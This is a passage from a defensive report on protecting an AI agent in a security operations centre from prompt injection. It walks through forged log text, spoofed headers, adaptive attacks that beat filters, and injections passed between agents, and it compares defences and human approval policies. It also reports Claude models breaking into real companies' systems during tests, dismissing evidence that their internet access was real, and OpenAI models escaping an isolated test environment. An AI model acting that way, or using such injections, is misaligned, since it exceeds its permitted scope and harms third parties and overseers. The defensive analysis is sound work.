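An organisation can find excess permissions by comparing what each agent has with what it needs. Tech Jacks Solutions suggests a spreadsheet with a row for each agent and resource, and columns for the required permission, the current permission, the reason and the owner. The current permissions should come from the cloud provider's or identity system's records, because design documents may be out of date. The organisation also has to compare its list of approved agents with those running, review the outside applications that staff have connected, and search every file the agents can read for stored tokens.

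Checking permissions one at a time misses dangerous combinations. Reading carriers' emails and rerouting shipments each look reasonable for the distributor's agent, but together they could let anyone who can email the company reroute its freight. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes checking for such combinations at the design stage, including permissions spread across several agents. An organisation can use the results of this check to decide where to split a role or add an approval step.

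### How Agent-Lock checks each action

Addington's Agent-Lock, from February 2026, combines many of these limits in one program. It sits between the agent and the systems that carry out its actions, treats the agent as an untrusted operator, and refuses requests by default.

The agent has to submit each action as a form with fixed fields for the type of action, the target, the justification, the risk level and how to undo it. The agent also lists its evidence, giving the source system, the log record and a confidence value for each item. For example, to isolate a warehouse computer, it might cite an endpoint record of contact with an attacker's server.

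A rule engine that contains no language model then checks the form against the organisation's own records. These list each computer's importance, from tier 0 (most critical) to tier 3, along with people's roles, maintenance windows and approved changes. The engine allows the action, blocks it or escalates it to a person. One rule stops the agent from isolating or shutting down a tier-0 computer, and another stops it from blocking an internet address if the evidence comes from a source with a low trust score. Each source's score depends on whether its earlier evidence proved sound.

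Action budgets limit how many disruptive actions the agent can take on each computer or account within a set period. A separate rule escalates when the agent takes more than three medium-risk actions in less than 60 seconds. An agent that acted every 25 seconds would never trigger this rule and could take 144 actions an hour, so budgets covering longer periods are also necessary.

The last check protects monitoring. Agent-Lock keeps a map of the connections that telemetry and login services depend on. Before allowing an action, it uses the map to predict whether the SOC would lose contact with any of those services, and blocks the action if so. It also checks sequences of actions, because one firewall change might leave the log collector with a single route and the next might close that route.

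Addington tested Agent-Lock on 50 synthetic cases, running each five times. Fifteen of the cases were adversarial. Ten of these contained injected text, and five contained forged logs that implicated the organisation's own systems.

| Result | GPT-4 agent alone | With the form only | With Agent-Lock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct actions carried out (20 real threats) | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Violations (15 unusual but harmless events) | 14% | 10% | 0% |
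| Violations (15 adversarial cases) | 22% | 18% | 0% |

The rules also blocked 6% of valid actions. The form achieved little by itself, since a hijacked agent can fill it in correctly. With the trust scores switched off, 8 of the 10 injections succeeded. That is puzzling, because the agent with no checks had a violation rate of only 22% in the adversarial cases. Addington doesn't explain the difference, though the two figures may be based on different definitions of success.

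These results cover only the checks on single requests. Addington hasn't yet tested the budgets or the reachability check. Fifteen adversarial cases are also very few, so even with no violations, the 95% confidence interval for the true violation rate extends up to about 22%.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Addington also proves that no action Agent-Lock allows can disrupt a tier-0 system, even if an attacker has altered a log record that the agent reads. Whether the rule allows an action depends only on the type of action and the target's label, so text in a log can't change the result. The proof assumes that the labels are correct, that each tool does only what the rules account for, and that the attacker can't edit the rules or labels.

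The labels are the hardest part to get right. If the distributor moved its warehouse software to a spare office computer and nobody updated the inventory, Agent-Lock would treat an essential system as an ordinary one. Even if someone updated the inventory immediately, the change could take up to about two hours to take effect, because Agent-Lock copies the inventory once an hour and caches the labels for up to another hour.

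The guarantee also covers only the actions that the rule lists. Addington's published sample rule lists isolation and shutdown, so a request to block the network gateway's address, like the one in Nguyen's test, would pass, and another check would have to stop it.

A rule against isolating critical servers also protects an intruder who has taken one over. If the agent correctly asked to isolate a hijacked domain controller, Agent-Lock would return an error and record the decision, but not page anyone. It would also refuse to isolate an unknown device plugged into a warehouse socket, such as an intruder's laptop, because it treats any computer missing from the inventory as tier 0. The distributor should change the verdict from block to escalate in both cases, so that a person can decide quickly.

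### A boundary that existed only in the prompt

Limits on an agent's permissions also fail when nobody checks that they are in place. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. Each model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems the exercise covered.

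Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three in more detail. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and accessed several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software registry, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company before it recognised that the company was real and stopped. The fourth incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6 in January. By July, Anthropic had reached two of the affected companies, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

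Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. It later also faulted the models for dismissing evidence that their internet access was real. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 test with clearer evidence, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. But Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

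The incidents are weak evidence of how often a SOC agent would exceed its limits, because these models had orders to attack and ran without the safeguards of released versions. They do show that telling an agent in its prompt not to use a connection is no substitute for closing it. Technical barriers can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

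Anthropic says that checking every internet path before a test and watching the logs during it are among the measures that could have exposed the open connection sooner. The distributor can check the limits it places on the agent in a similar way, using the agent's credentials and some test computers. Someone tries to open an outside website from the agent's machine, isolate a test computer labelled tier 0, edit the agent's rules and carry out a sixth isolation within an hour. The systems should block all four attempts and record each one where the agent can't delete the record.

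## Keeping injected text from choosing the action

Even with limited permissions, the distributor's agent can block addresses, isolate computers, disable accounts and hold shipments. Injected text can still influence which of these actions it takes and what it targets. Technical defences are meant to block that influence at different points between the log and the tool. Each has a drawback, usually that the agent can no longer see some evidence or do some of its work.

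### Filters

A filter is a separate program, often a small trained model, that checks text before the agent reads it and flags anything that looks like an injection. An organisation can add one without changing the agent, so filters are usually the easiest defence to try.

Shah tested four filters on the 32 attack texts in LogJack. Microsoft's Prompt Shield caught one, the text with the most obvious override marker, and Google's Model Armor caught none. An open-source detector from Protect AI caught one but also flagged a harmless record. Amazon's filter doesn't inspect what tools return, so it never examined the logs. A filter that checks only what users type will miss every indirect injection, so buyers should ask whether a filter also inspects tool output.

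The filters caught the same texts when Shah presented them without the log formatting. Shah calls this effect of the formatting "contextual camouflage". Developers train these filters mostly on blatant attempts to override a model's instructions. Timestamps, service names, error codes and an invented procedure number make the text resemble ordinary operations material, where recommended commands are normal.

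Pasquini and colleagues had a similar result with their false diagnoses. Microsoft's filter and one from Meta missed all of them, and a research detector called DataSentinel caught 15%. None of the three flagged a clean line of telemetry.

Stricter filters can seriously impair an agent's work in a SOC. *SecureCAI* (Ali, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter that flags improbable text, and accuracy on ordinary security tasks fell from 91.5% to 75.0%. Filters can flag malicious code and deceptive emails as attacks, but the agent has to read them to do its job.

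All these tests used fixed texts, whereas a real attacker can revise a text that fails. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapt. The automated attacks proposed new wordings, scored the results, kept the best and repeated. The original evaluations of most of the defences had found attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, including Model Armor. More than 500 people also took part in an attack competition, and between them they succeeded in every scenario.

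In the filter tests, the automated attacker could see the filter's confidence score after each attempt. A stranger writing to the distributor's web log gets much weaker feedback, perhaps only whether the firewall has blocked them, but they could rent the same commercial filter and practise on it first. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks, which is a reasonable basis for using one.

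### Masking what outsiders wrote

Pasquini and colleagues' defence, AIOpsShield, replaces everything outsiders wrote with neutral labels before the agent reads the record, without trying to judge whether the text is malicious.

After marker tracing, a language model writes a search pattern for each log format to locate the fields that outsiders can fill. The surrounding program tests each pattern on sample lines filled with random characters and sends failed patterns back to the model. Attackers can't influence this step, because the samples contain no outside text. The researchers still recommend that a person check the patterns.

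One example is a failed login on the test social network in which the attacker put the false diagnosis in the username and referrer fields.

| | The log line, shortened |
| --- | --- |
| Before masking | User login failure: User: *(attacker's false diagnosis)* is not registered, referrer: *(attacker's false diagnosis)* |
| After masking | User login failure: User: User#12 is not registered, referrer: Referrer_url#16 |

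The agent still learns that someone tried to log in with an unregistered name, and when, but it doesn't see the name itself. The same value always gets the same label, so the agent can tell that User#12 tried forty times or also appears in another log. Analysts can still read the original in storage.

When the researchers repeated their main attacks with masking on, none succeeded, compared with about 90% without it. Masking kept the injected text from reaching the model, so it should also work against cleverer wording and with newer models. But it fails if the tracing missed a field or if a log has no regular structure for a pattern to match. It also doesn't block text that arrives by another route, such as a malicious tool.

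The design assumes that an agent rarely needs text from outsiders to diagnose a fault. To test this, the researchers gave an agent 12 faults, three times each, with no attacker involved. It succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without masking and 17 with it. This is weaker support than it looks, because the agent failed five of the 12 tasks every time in both conditions, so those tasks couldn't have revealed any loss from masking. The faults were also misconfigured ports and missing database users, and diagnosing those doesn't require text from outsiders.

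In security work, the attacker's text is often the evidence. An attack on a database may be recognisable only from the web address the attacker requested, a deceptive email from its wording, and an intruder's scheduled task from the command it runs. If the agent sees only a placeholder such as "Command#7", it can't distinguish a nightly backup from a malicious program. Pasquini and colleagues expect their attack to work in SOCs too, but they didn't test whether their defence would.

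The distributor can mask some fields completely and pass on findings about others. Browser identifiers rarely decide a case, so they can be masked. For requested addresses, fixed code can run the usual detection rules on the original text and attach a finding, such as "matches a known database attack", to the label. A reputation service can do the same for links in email. This preserves much of the evidence without the original wording, but only for attacks that someone has already written a rule for. A new kind of attack would reach the agent as a label with no finding attached.

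### Provenance rules for actions

A provenance rule lets the model read outside text but restricts which values can go into an action. Nguyen requires every argument of a privileged action to come from a trusted field that a parser extracted from a record. Arguments can't come from the model's free-text reasoning, because log content may have contaminated it.

Suppose an email to the distributor claims that the label-printing computer in warehouse 2 is infected, and the model responds by generating a request to isolate that computer. Nguyen's rule blocks the request unless the computer's name comes from a trusted field, such as the device name in an endpoint alert. This rule is the core of the defence that stopped the attacks in all eight of Nguyen's scenarios.

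The check has to run outside the model. An organisation can use provenance labels in two ways.

In the first, the model sees the labels and is told to refuse actions based on untrusted text. In the second, a separate program blocks such actions whatever the model decides. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) argues for the separate program, partly because adaptive attacks have beaten defences that rely on the model's own judgement. The direct evidence is limited to a small trial in which a built-in warning didn't stop an agent called OpenClaw from acting on planted text. The proposed program also refuses any action whose provenance record is missing or out of date.

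Nguyen's rule also has a gap, because a parser can correctly extract an address that an attacker has forged. Many websites sit behind a relay that passes on each visitor's address in a header, but a visitor can send the same header with any address in it. If the relay keeps the visitor's version and the log collector stores it as the source address, the attacker controls a field that the rule treats as trusted.

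*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) measured a similar failure. The system it describes hides high-risk tools from an agent until a value shows that someone has authorised their use. No injections succeeded while the value's provenance was intact. When the injected text could forge the value, 25% succeeded, the same rate as for a simpler version that ignored risk. Addington's trust scores for evidence sources have the same weakness, since a log with a good record can start carrying forged headers.

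A provenance rule also does little to stop an agent from ignoring a real attack. The agent needs only the case number to close an alert, and that number comes from a trusted field. The attacker's text has to change the agent's verdict, which the rule doesn't check.

### Separating reading from acting

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the stricter principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must have no way to trigger a consequential action. They doubt that general-purpose agents can meet this standard with current language models, so they describe six designs for agents with narrower jobs.

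| Design | How it works | What outside text can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Affect the choice, if the request itself contains outside text |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any data | Change what goes into a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Make the answer about its own document wrong |
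| Dual model | One model plans and calls tools; another reads untrusted text and has no tools | Corrupt the values that the second model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the untrusted data | Corrupt the data that the program passes to its tools |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Affect the step that ran before the deletion |

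Map-reduce suits part of a SOC's work. The distributor could have a model read each of 500 log entries separately and answer whether it shows a failed login, then have ordinary code count the answers. An attacker could corrupt the answers about their own entries but not the rest. But Pandey and Bhujang's tests of fixed output showed that restricting an answer doesn't make it correct.

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", from October 2025, is a quicker test. An agent working without supervision should do no more than two of these three things in one session: process untrusted input, have access to sensitive systems or private data, and change things or communicate with the outside. An agent that reads attackers' log entries, searches company email and disables accounts does all three, so under the rule it needs a person's approval or another reliable check.

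### How CaMeL runs a plan

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, adds a program to the dual-model design. Suppose an analyst asks it to investigate a login alert and block the source if it tried more than 20 usernames and doesn't belong to a customer or supplier. A privileged model receives this request and the tool descriptions, but none of the logs. It writes a short program that fetches the records, counts the usernames, looks up the address and, if both conditions hold, calls the blocking tool.

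An interpreter, which is conventional software, then runs the program. If a step requires reading prose, such as finding a carrier's name in an email, the interpreter gives the email to a quarantined model that has no tools. The interpreter stores the answer in a variable whose value the privileged model never sees. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the interpreter also tags these values so that it can check them against security policies when the program calls a tool. A sentence in a username field therefore can't add a step to the program, because the model that writes the program never reads that sentence.

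The sentence can still affect which part of the plan runs. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this "branch steering" in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. They showed that a fake cookie notice could lead an agent operating a computer through its screen to an attacker's website. The plan already included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the attacker only had to make something else on the screen look like one. In a SOC, a plan might ask the quarantined model whether some activity was approved maintenance, and close the alert if so. A forged note from an administrator could then produce the wrong answer without breaking any of CaMeL's rules about the plan.

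### Whether an investigation fits a plan

An investigator often can't choose the third query before seeing the result of the second. In the distributor's first case, a strange program led to an email, and the email led to a foreign login. Pasquini and colleagues think defences based on policies or expected behaviour are a poor fit for such loosely defined work. Similarly, Foerster and colleagues find that CaMeL works poorly when the next step depends on untrusted data, as does Fides, a related system that plans one step at a time but hides the tools' results from the planner.

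Writing more branches in advance helps somewhat. Foerster and colleagues' plans for screen-based tasks averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 calls and 4 branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo, a standard test of agents on simulated office tasks. With the larger plans, agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models working without the restriction. Nobody has measured the equivalent loss for security investigations. It could be larger, because intruders try to be unpredictable, which makes their actions harder to plan for than cookie notices.

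Routine alerts suit this approach better. Before calling a model, Elastic, which sells security software, uses fixed database queries for any check they can settle. Queries are cheaper and give the same answer each time, and injected text can't change what they do. Elastic also found that one investigation method worked well for workstation alerts, which follow a consistent pattern, while logs from online services needed more specialised agents.

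For the remaining cases, the distributor can let one agent investigate freely with the read-only credential. To request a mitigation, the agent sends a record number and one choice from a fixed list, such as "isolate". Fixed code then fetches the computer's name from the record and applies the provenance rule and permission limits. This falls short of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' principle, because injected text could still lead the agent to choose the wrong record. But the text can't supply its own target or an action that isn't on the list.

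The restricted handover matters because one agent's prose can carry an injection to the next. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A user asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. One agent fetched the applicants' records, which contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider. A second agent put the summary into a written request to a third agent, which handled messaging. The third agent's planner treated that request as its user's instruction, so it planned the email to the outsider as well. A triage agent that writes a case summary for a response agent could pass on an injection in the same way.

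Peters-Gill and colleagues closed this gap by sending trusted instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent, and never with separate channels. The separate-channel version completed fewer legitimate tasks, though the loss was modest for the strongest models.

CaMeL's design is a better argument for it than those percentages, because the planner never receives the injected text and so can't follow instructions in it. The percentages come from an extension of AgentDojo, and *LogAct* (2026) found that a leading model with no added defence already had an attack success rate of zero on the original AgentDojo. That model's training data may have included the test.

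In 2026, CaMeL is still mainly a research design. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that CaMeL's plans are written in a form of Python, whose flexibility makes it hard to prove in advance what a plan will do, and proposes a stricter language for company use. *CaMeLoT* adds checks that run before the plan does. There appears to be no published account of a SOC product using CaMeL for investigations, so a buyer who wants this separation will probably have to build it or press a supplier for it.

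### Training the model

Developers can also train a model to treat text in evidence as data. Ali and colleagues' SecureCAI does this for SOC assistants. Its five written principles include keeping an analyst's instructions separate from the content of logs and emails. The researchers used pairs of responses to train a model to prefer the one that followed the principles over the one that broke them. They also trained it to avoid known unsafe responses and added a step that cleans the input.

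Average attack success fell from 80.4% to 4.3%, and from 87.3% to 4.2% for text in logs. Accuracy on ordinary tasks rose from 91.5% to 95.1%, but responses took about 23% longer. This approach is attractive for security work because, unlike masking, it leaves the attacker's text available as evidence.

However, the evidence has serious weaknesses. Ali and colleagues don't name the model they started from. They give the same figure, 51,750, for the training pairs and the adversarial test samples, without explaining how they kept the two apart. If the sets overlap, the 4.3% partly reflects memorization. The 7.9% success rate for four kinds of attack they left out of training is more informative. At that rate, ten independent attempts would have a 56% chance of at least one success.

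The tests also measured what the assistant wrote, not which tools it called. The researchers report how closely responses matched the principles under increasingly strong attacks, including adaptive ones, but this doesn't measure how often the attacks worked. The results call for caution because Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attack raised the success rate against one model trained to resist injections to 96%, from a reported 2% on a fixed test.

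### One forged alert through every layer

The distributor now combines these defences and tries them on a forged alert. The details are illustrative. At 3:20 one morning, an outsider makes 300 failed login attempts on the order-tracking site. The outsider wants the agent to block the address of a carrier's booking system, so that no pickup confirmations arrive before the morning shift. The carrier moved to a new address last week, and the distributor's list of suppliers still has the old address.

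The username field of each request contains a false diagnosis that identifies the carrier's address as the cause and recommends blocking it. Each request also has a forged header containing that address, which the log collector stores as the source address.

| Layer | False diagnosis | Forged address |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filter | Passes as an ordinary operations note | Passes, because it is a normal address |
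| Masking | Becomes "Username#88" | Stays, because the agent needs an address to block |
| Trained model | Never reaches the model | Looks like evidence of a real attack |
| Fixed plan | Can't add a step | Leads to the branch that blocks the source |
| Provenance rule | Can't supply an address | Passes, because it comes from a trusted field |
| Permission limits | Can't add a tool or a target | Passes, because the supplier list is out of date |

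The attacker's sentence has no effect, but the agent still blocks the carrier because it follows its instructions using false evidence. A false vehicle position would mislead it in much the same way.

The distributor fixes the relay by configuring it to discard any address header a visitor sends and write in the address it received the connection from. The provenance rule then accepts only the relay's value. A web login needs traffic in both directions, so an outsider can't easily complete one while faking the carrier's address. When the distributor repeats the test, the agent blocks the address that sent the requests. The distributor also updates its supplier list, which alone would have prevented the first block.

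A second test checks what happens if masking fails. The distributor turns off the username pattern, so the false diagnosis reaches the model. The filter misses it again. The trained model may accept it too, and these two failures are likely to occur together because the text resembles normal operations notes. The provenance rule still rejects the carrier's address because it doesn't depend on recognising the text.

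In a third test, the requests come from the carrier's real address, as they would if an intruder had taken over one of its computers, so the address passes every technical check. Blocking it would stop the attack but also the morning's pickup confirmations. Someone at the distributor has to decide in advance whether the agent may block the address anyway.

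## Deciding which actions need authorisation first

When an attack comes from the carrier's real address, someone at the distributor can decide whether to block that address when the alert arrives at 3:20, or the company can decide months earlier in a written policy. Both are forms of authorisation, which is an accountable person's permission for a stated action, given for one case or in advance for a defined class of cases. The distributor has to decide which actions need a person's approval each time and which a standing permission can cover.

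### The case for asking first

The argument for approval starts with outsiders' ability to trigger alerts and influence the evidence. An attacker can therefore choose when to mislead the agent and about which computer, so the agent's mistakes are not spread at random.

Technical defences reduce this influence but don't remove it. The distributor's forged address passed every defence it reached. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) accepts that no mitigation strategy gives complete protection.

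Some mistakes, such as sending a shipment to a thief, are also expensive or impossible to undo, and someone has to take responsibility for them. A customer whose goods have disappeared can't hold an agent responsible, and the Directorate wants the human defender to remain accountable.

These premises make a good case for requiring a person's approval before actions that are hard to undo, but the argument is incomplete because they don't show that a reviewer would notice the agent's occasional serious mistakes. An analyst who sees the same forged address may approve the same wrong block.

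Accountability doesn't always require approval of each action. Addington argues that if a fixed policy determines what an agent may do and the system logs each decision, an investigation after an accident can focus on whether the policy was correct. A named person can be accountable for the policy. Case-by-case approval is therefore justified only if it stops mistakes that a policy would let through.

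### The case for acting at once

Waiting for approval gives an intruder time to move to another system. The security industry has long measured "breakout time", the period between an intruder's first access and that move. CrowdStrike (2026) puts the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes, down from 48 minutes in 2024, and the fastest at 27 seconds.

Expansión's *Los ciberdelincuentes ya usan IA y pueden requerir solo 27 segundos* (2026) notes that the average covers only incidents in which CrowdStrike saw the intruder move to another system, so it doesn't mean that every intruder spreads within half an hour. The article also notes that CrowdStrike didn't attribute the 27-second case to AI.

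Attacks run by AI agents have since made breakout time a less useful measure. *AI agents are making security’s breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) describes an agent inside an Argentine healthcare organisation's network. When security controls blocked its first attempt, it switched tactics within 29 seconds and targeted the domain controller. Seventeen minutes later it had taken five scrambled passwords from that server. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told Columbus that human attackers issue dozens of commands an hour and AI agents about 1,500. In July 2026, an AI agent completed an attack on one of Amazon's decoy systems in 12 minutes and 42 seconds.

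CrowdStrike used to aim to detect an intrusion in one minute, investigate it in ten and fix it in 60. Meyers now calls that target "kind of dead", and the company hasn't settled on a replacement for breakout time.

Defenders also have little time to respond to stolen passwords. Help Net Security's *An average of 8 minutes is all hackers need to log in* (2026) reports on 27 confirmed cases in which malicious software collected passwords and other login data. The attackers used this data to log in an average of eight minutes after infection. A 15-minute approval would often come too late to keep such an attacker out of the account, though it could still limit what they did there.

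Other stages are slower. Sophos (2026) found that intruders took 3.4 hours to reach Active Directory, the Microsoft system that manages a company's accounts. In the fastest cases that Palo Alto Networks investigated, attackers went from first access to stealing data in 72 minutes. A ten-minute approval leaves time to prevent harm in both. All these companies sell security products or services, and their figures measure different stages in different sets of incidents, so none of the figures can serve as a general deadline for approval.

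The time of day may matter more than the averages. Sophos found that attackers deployed 88% of ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, outside business hours. An approval that takes five minutes on a Tuesday afternoon may take two hours on a Sunday night.

An attack on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure in September 2026 shows how slow human response can be. According to Columbus, the institute detected the intrusion in 19 minutes but took 19 hours to begin responding and another nine hours to contain the attack. A staffed SOC should be faster, because the institute relies on volunteers who had to gather in person. But an agent that investigated in 60 seconds would have saved little time if it had to wait for those volunteers before acting.

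Addington makes the general objection that if a person reviews every decision, the agent only makes recommendations and loses its main advantage, speed.

### The precedent of automatic firewalls

In an interview with IT-Online, Sasha Slankamenac of the technology company Dariel argues that autonomous action is nothing new in security, since firewalls have blocked traffic without human approval for decades. He would let an agent isolate a single laptop or block a known malicious domain within seconds when the evidence is clear. Managers would say which processes can tolerate this, and accept that perhaps one or two percent of the actions will be mistakes that someone has to reverse by hand.

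The precedent is sound but weaker than it seems, because the administrator who wrote the firewall's rule authorised a defined class of blocks in advance. Anyone can read the rule and work out what it will do with a given packet. An agent, however, chooses among several actions and targets after reading text that outsiders may have written, and nobody can list its decisions beforehand. The attacks on DenyHosts and Fail2ban also showed that outsiders could make even fixed rules block innocent addresses.

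Firewalls are therefore a good precedent for letting an agent take narrow actions under a standing permission, but they offer little support for letting one disable any account it finds suspicious. Slankamenac himself wants an agent's authority to shrink as its actions become harder to reverse, reach more systems or change who has access to what, and he would prohibit some actions entirely.

### A rule for choosing

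We can weigh the two arguments by comparing expected harms. Let *q* be the chance that the agent's proposed action is right, and *H* the harm if it is wrong. If the agent acts alone, the expected harm from wrong actions is (1 − *q*) × *H*.

With approval, a reviewer stops a share *r* of the wrong actions, so approval saves (1 − *q*) × *r* × *H*. It also has two costs. When the threat is real, waiting causes an extra loss *D*, which has an expected value of *q* × *D*. Each review also costs *k* in staff time. The company should therefore require approval when

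(1 − *q*) × *r* × *H* > *q* × *D* + *k*

Suppose the distributor's agent is right 90% of the time, a reviewer stops 80% of wrong actions, and a review costs $20. The table compares isolating an office laptop with isolating the server that runs the warehouse software. All the figures are illustrative.

| | Office laptop | Warehouse server |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm of a wrong isolation (*H*) | $300 | $400,000 |
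| Loss from delay if the threat is real (*D*) | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Expected saving from approval | $24 | $32,000 |
| Expected cost of approval | $4,520 | $18,020 |
| Better choice | Act at once | Ask first |

The laptop result is robust because approval would pay for itself only if the agent were right less than about 4% of the time. The server result is much less robust, and would change if wrongly isolating a server cost less than about $225,000.

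The same rule applies to closing alerts. Delaying the closure of a false alarm costs almost nothing, so *D* is close to zero. If wrongly closing a real alert costs $50,000 on average, a $20 review is worth paying for when at least one in 2,000 of the agent's closures is wrong. Suppliers usually treat closing alerts as one of the safest tasks to automate, because anyone can reopen a case. They are right that volume is a problem, since an analyst who checks a thousand closures a day won't stop 80% of the mistakes. But the distributor shouldn't assume that an action is harmless just because it doesn't change any computer.

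The formula leaves out the cost of wrongly rejecting correct actions. If the reviewer rejected 5% of correct server isolations, and each rejection led to $200,000 of damage, the expected cost of approval would rise from $18,020 to $27,020. Asking first would still be slightly better.

### How attackers and absent reviewers change the answer

The values in the formula can change during an attack. The next table changes one value at a time for the warehouse server.

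| Change | Saving from approval | Cost of approval | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $32,000 | $18,020 | Ask first |
| Agent is right 95% of the time | $16,000 | $19,020 | Act at once |
| Agent is right 50% of the time | $160,000 | $10,020 | Ask first |
| Reviewer stops only 20% of wrong actions | $8,000 | $18,020 | Act at once |
| Waiting costs $40,000 instead of $20,000 | $32,000 | $36,020 | Act at once |

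An attacker can lower *q*. Suppose the agent was right about servers in 95% of last year's alerts, so the distributor lets it isolate servers without approval. An outsider then learns to forge evidence against the warehouse server, and the agent is right about only half the alerts of that kind. Isolating the server without approval now has an expected cost of $200,000 per alert, compared with about $50,000 with approval. The distributor should therefore estimate *q* separately for alerts that outsiders can trigger or whose evidence they can write, and assume that someone is trying to mislead the agent.

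The agent shouldn't supply that estimate itself. Text that leads it to a wrong verdict can also make it confident in that verdict.

If the reviewer stops only 20% of wrong actions, requiring approval for the server is no longer worthwhile, because the delay causes more loss than the few mistakes that approval prevents. The break-even point is about 45%, so the distributor needs to measure *r*, the share of wrong actions the reviewer stops, instead of assuming that the reviewer catches enough of them.

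The formula compares only two options, so that result doesn't mean the agent should isolate the server without approval. Doing so still has an expected cost of $40,000. An analyst could instead investigate from the start and carry out any isolation. If this slower response raised the loss from a real threat to $40,000, its expected cost would be $36,000 plus the analyst's time, assuming the analyst didn't isolate the server by mistake. When reviewers approve requests without checking them, taking the action away from the agent can be better than either letting it act alone or requiring approval.

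The last row of the table shows the Sunday-night problem. Once waiting costs more than about $35,500, approval costs more than it saves, even with a good reviewer. Paying someone to be on call lowers *D* and may be cheaper than accepting either the delay or the agent's mistakes.

Because the formula relies heavily on rough estimates, it should operate only within hard limits. Agent-Lock similarly never relaxes a safety rule to spare an analyst an interruption, but it avoids paging anyone about low-risk actions that are based on trusted evidence and stay within their budget.

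### Five grades of authority

The choice between acting and asking leaves out some useful options in between. The distributor uses five grades.

In the lowest grade, the agent has standing permission to act without asking first, but it must report what it did and why. For example, it can isolate an office laptop and then tell the on-call analyst, who can reverse the isolation.

The second grade covers temporary actions. The agent acts at once, but the effect ends at a set time unless a person extends it. The precautions that Sophos's Aaron Bugal described to PCQuest, such as preventing a user from opening new sessions, would suit this grade.

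A temporary action can also limit losses while the agent waits for approval. Suppose a narrow tool could cut the warehouse server's connections to the internet for 15 minutes while leaving the warehouses connected to it. A wrong cut costs $2,000, and a correct one reduces the loss caused by waiting from $20,000 to $4,000. If the agent makes the cut and asks a person whether to isolate the server completely, the expected cost is $11,820, compared with $26,020 for approval alone and $40,000 for letting the agent isolate the server by itself.

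Each temporary action needs a sensible default for when nobody responds. Unblocking an address is usually fine, but releasing a held shipment could hand it to a thief waiting in the yard. Renewals also have to count towards the cap, or an attacker who keeps triggering the same alert could turn a 15-minute interruption into an all-night outage.

An action in the third grade needs one person's approval before the agent takes it, and that person should know what it would disrupt. A security analyst can judge whether a label-printing computer looks infected, but the warehouse manager knows whether 200 parcels are about to leave.

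The fourth grade requires two approvers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes this control, called dual authorisation, in its catalogue *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). NIST also tells organisations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals when public safety calls for an immediate response.

If two reviewers work independently and each stops 80% of wrong actions, together they stop 96%. For the warehouse server, the second reviewer would prevent another $6,400 of expected harm, so adding one is worthwhile if the extra wait adds less than about $7,100 to the loss from a real threat. If the second reviewer approves because the first one did, the two together still stop only about 80% of wrong actions, and the extra wait has no benefit. The distributor therefore picks reviewers who check different things,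 such as one from security and one from the team that runs the server.

The last grade is "never", which means the agent can't take the action even with approval. A person who needs it done does it another way, using their own credentials.

The distributor assigns its actions as follows. These grades apply within the permission limits it has already set.

| Grade | Actions |
| --- | --- |
| Act and report | Isolate an office computer |
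| Temporary action | Block an unknown outside address for 24 hours; disable an ordinary employee's account for an hour; hold a shipment until the logistics staff arrive |
| One approver | Isolate a label-printing computer; reroute a shipment before loading; close an alert when the verdict depends on text an outsider could write |
| Two approvers | Raise the hourly cap on isolations during an outbreak |
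| Never | Isolate an essential server; change a firewall rule; delete logs; edit the agent's own limits; send goods to an address that isn't on the original order |

The warehouse server is in the last row even though approval is the better option under the formula. The agent can prepare the case for isolating it and page someone, but that person carries out the isolation. This keeps the benefit of approval without giving the agent a credential that could stop all three warehouses.

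Shah proposes a simpler scheme in which software automatically approves read actions, requires approval for changes, and blocks shell commands and changes to access rights. It is easier to set up and would have stopped most of the attacks in LogJack. It would be too slow for some actions in a SOC, because isolating a laptop and rerouting a lorry both count as changes and so need approval.

### What official guidance recommends

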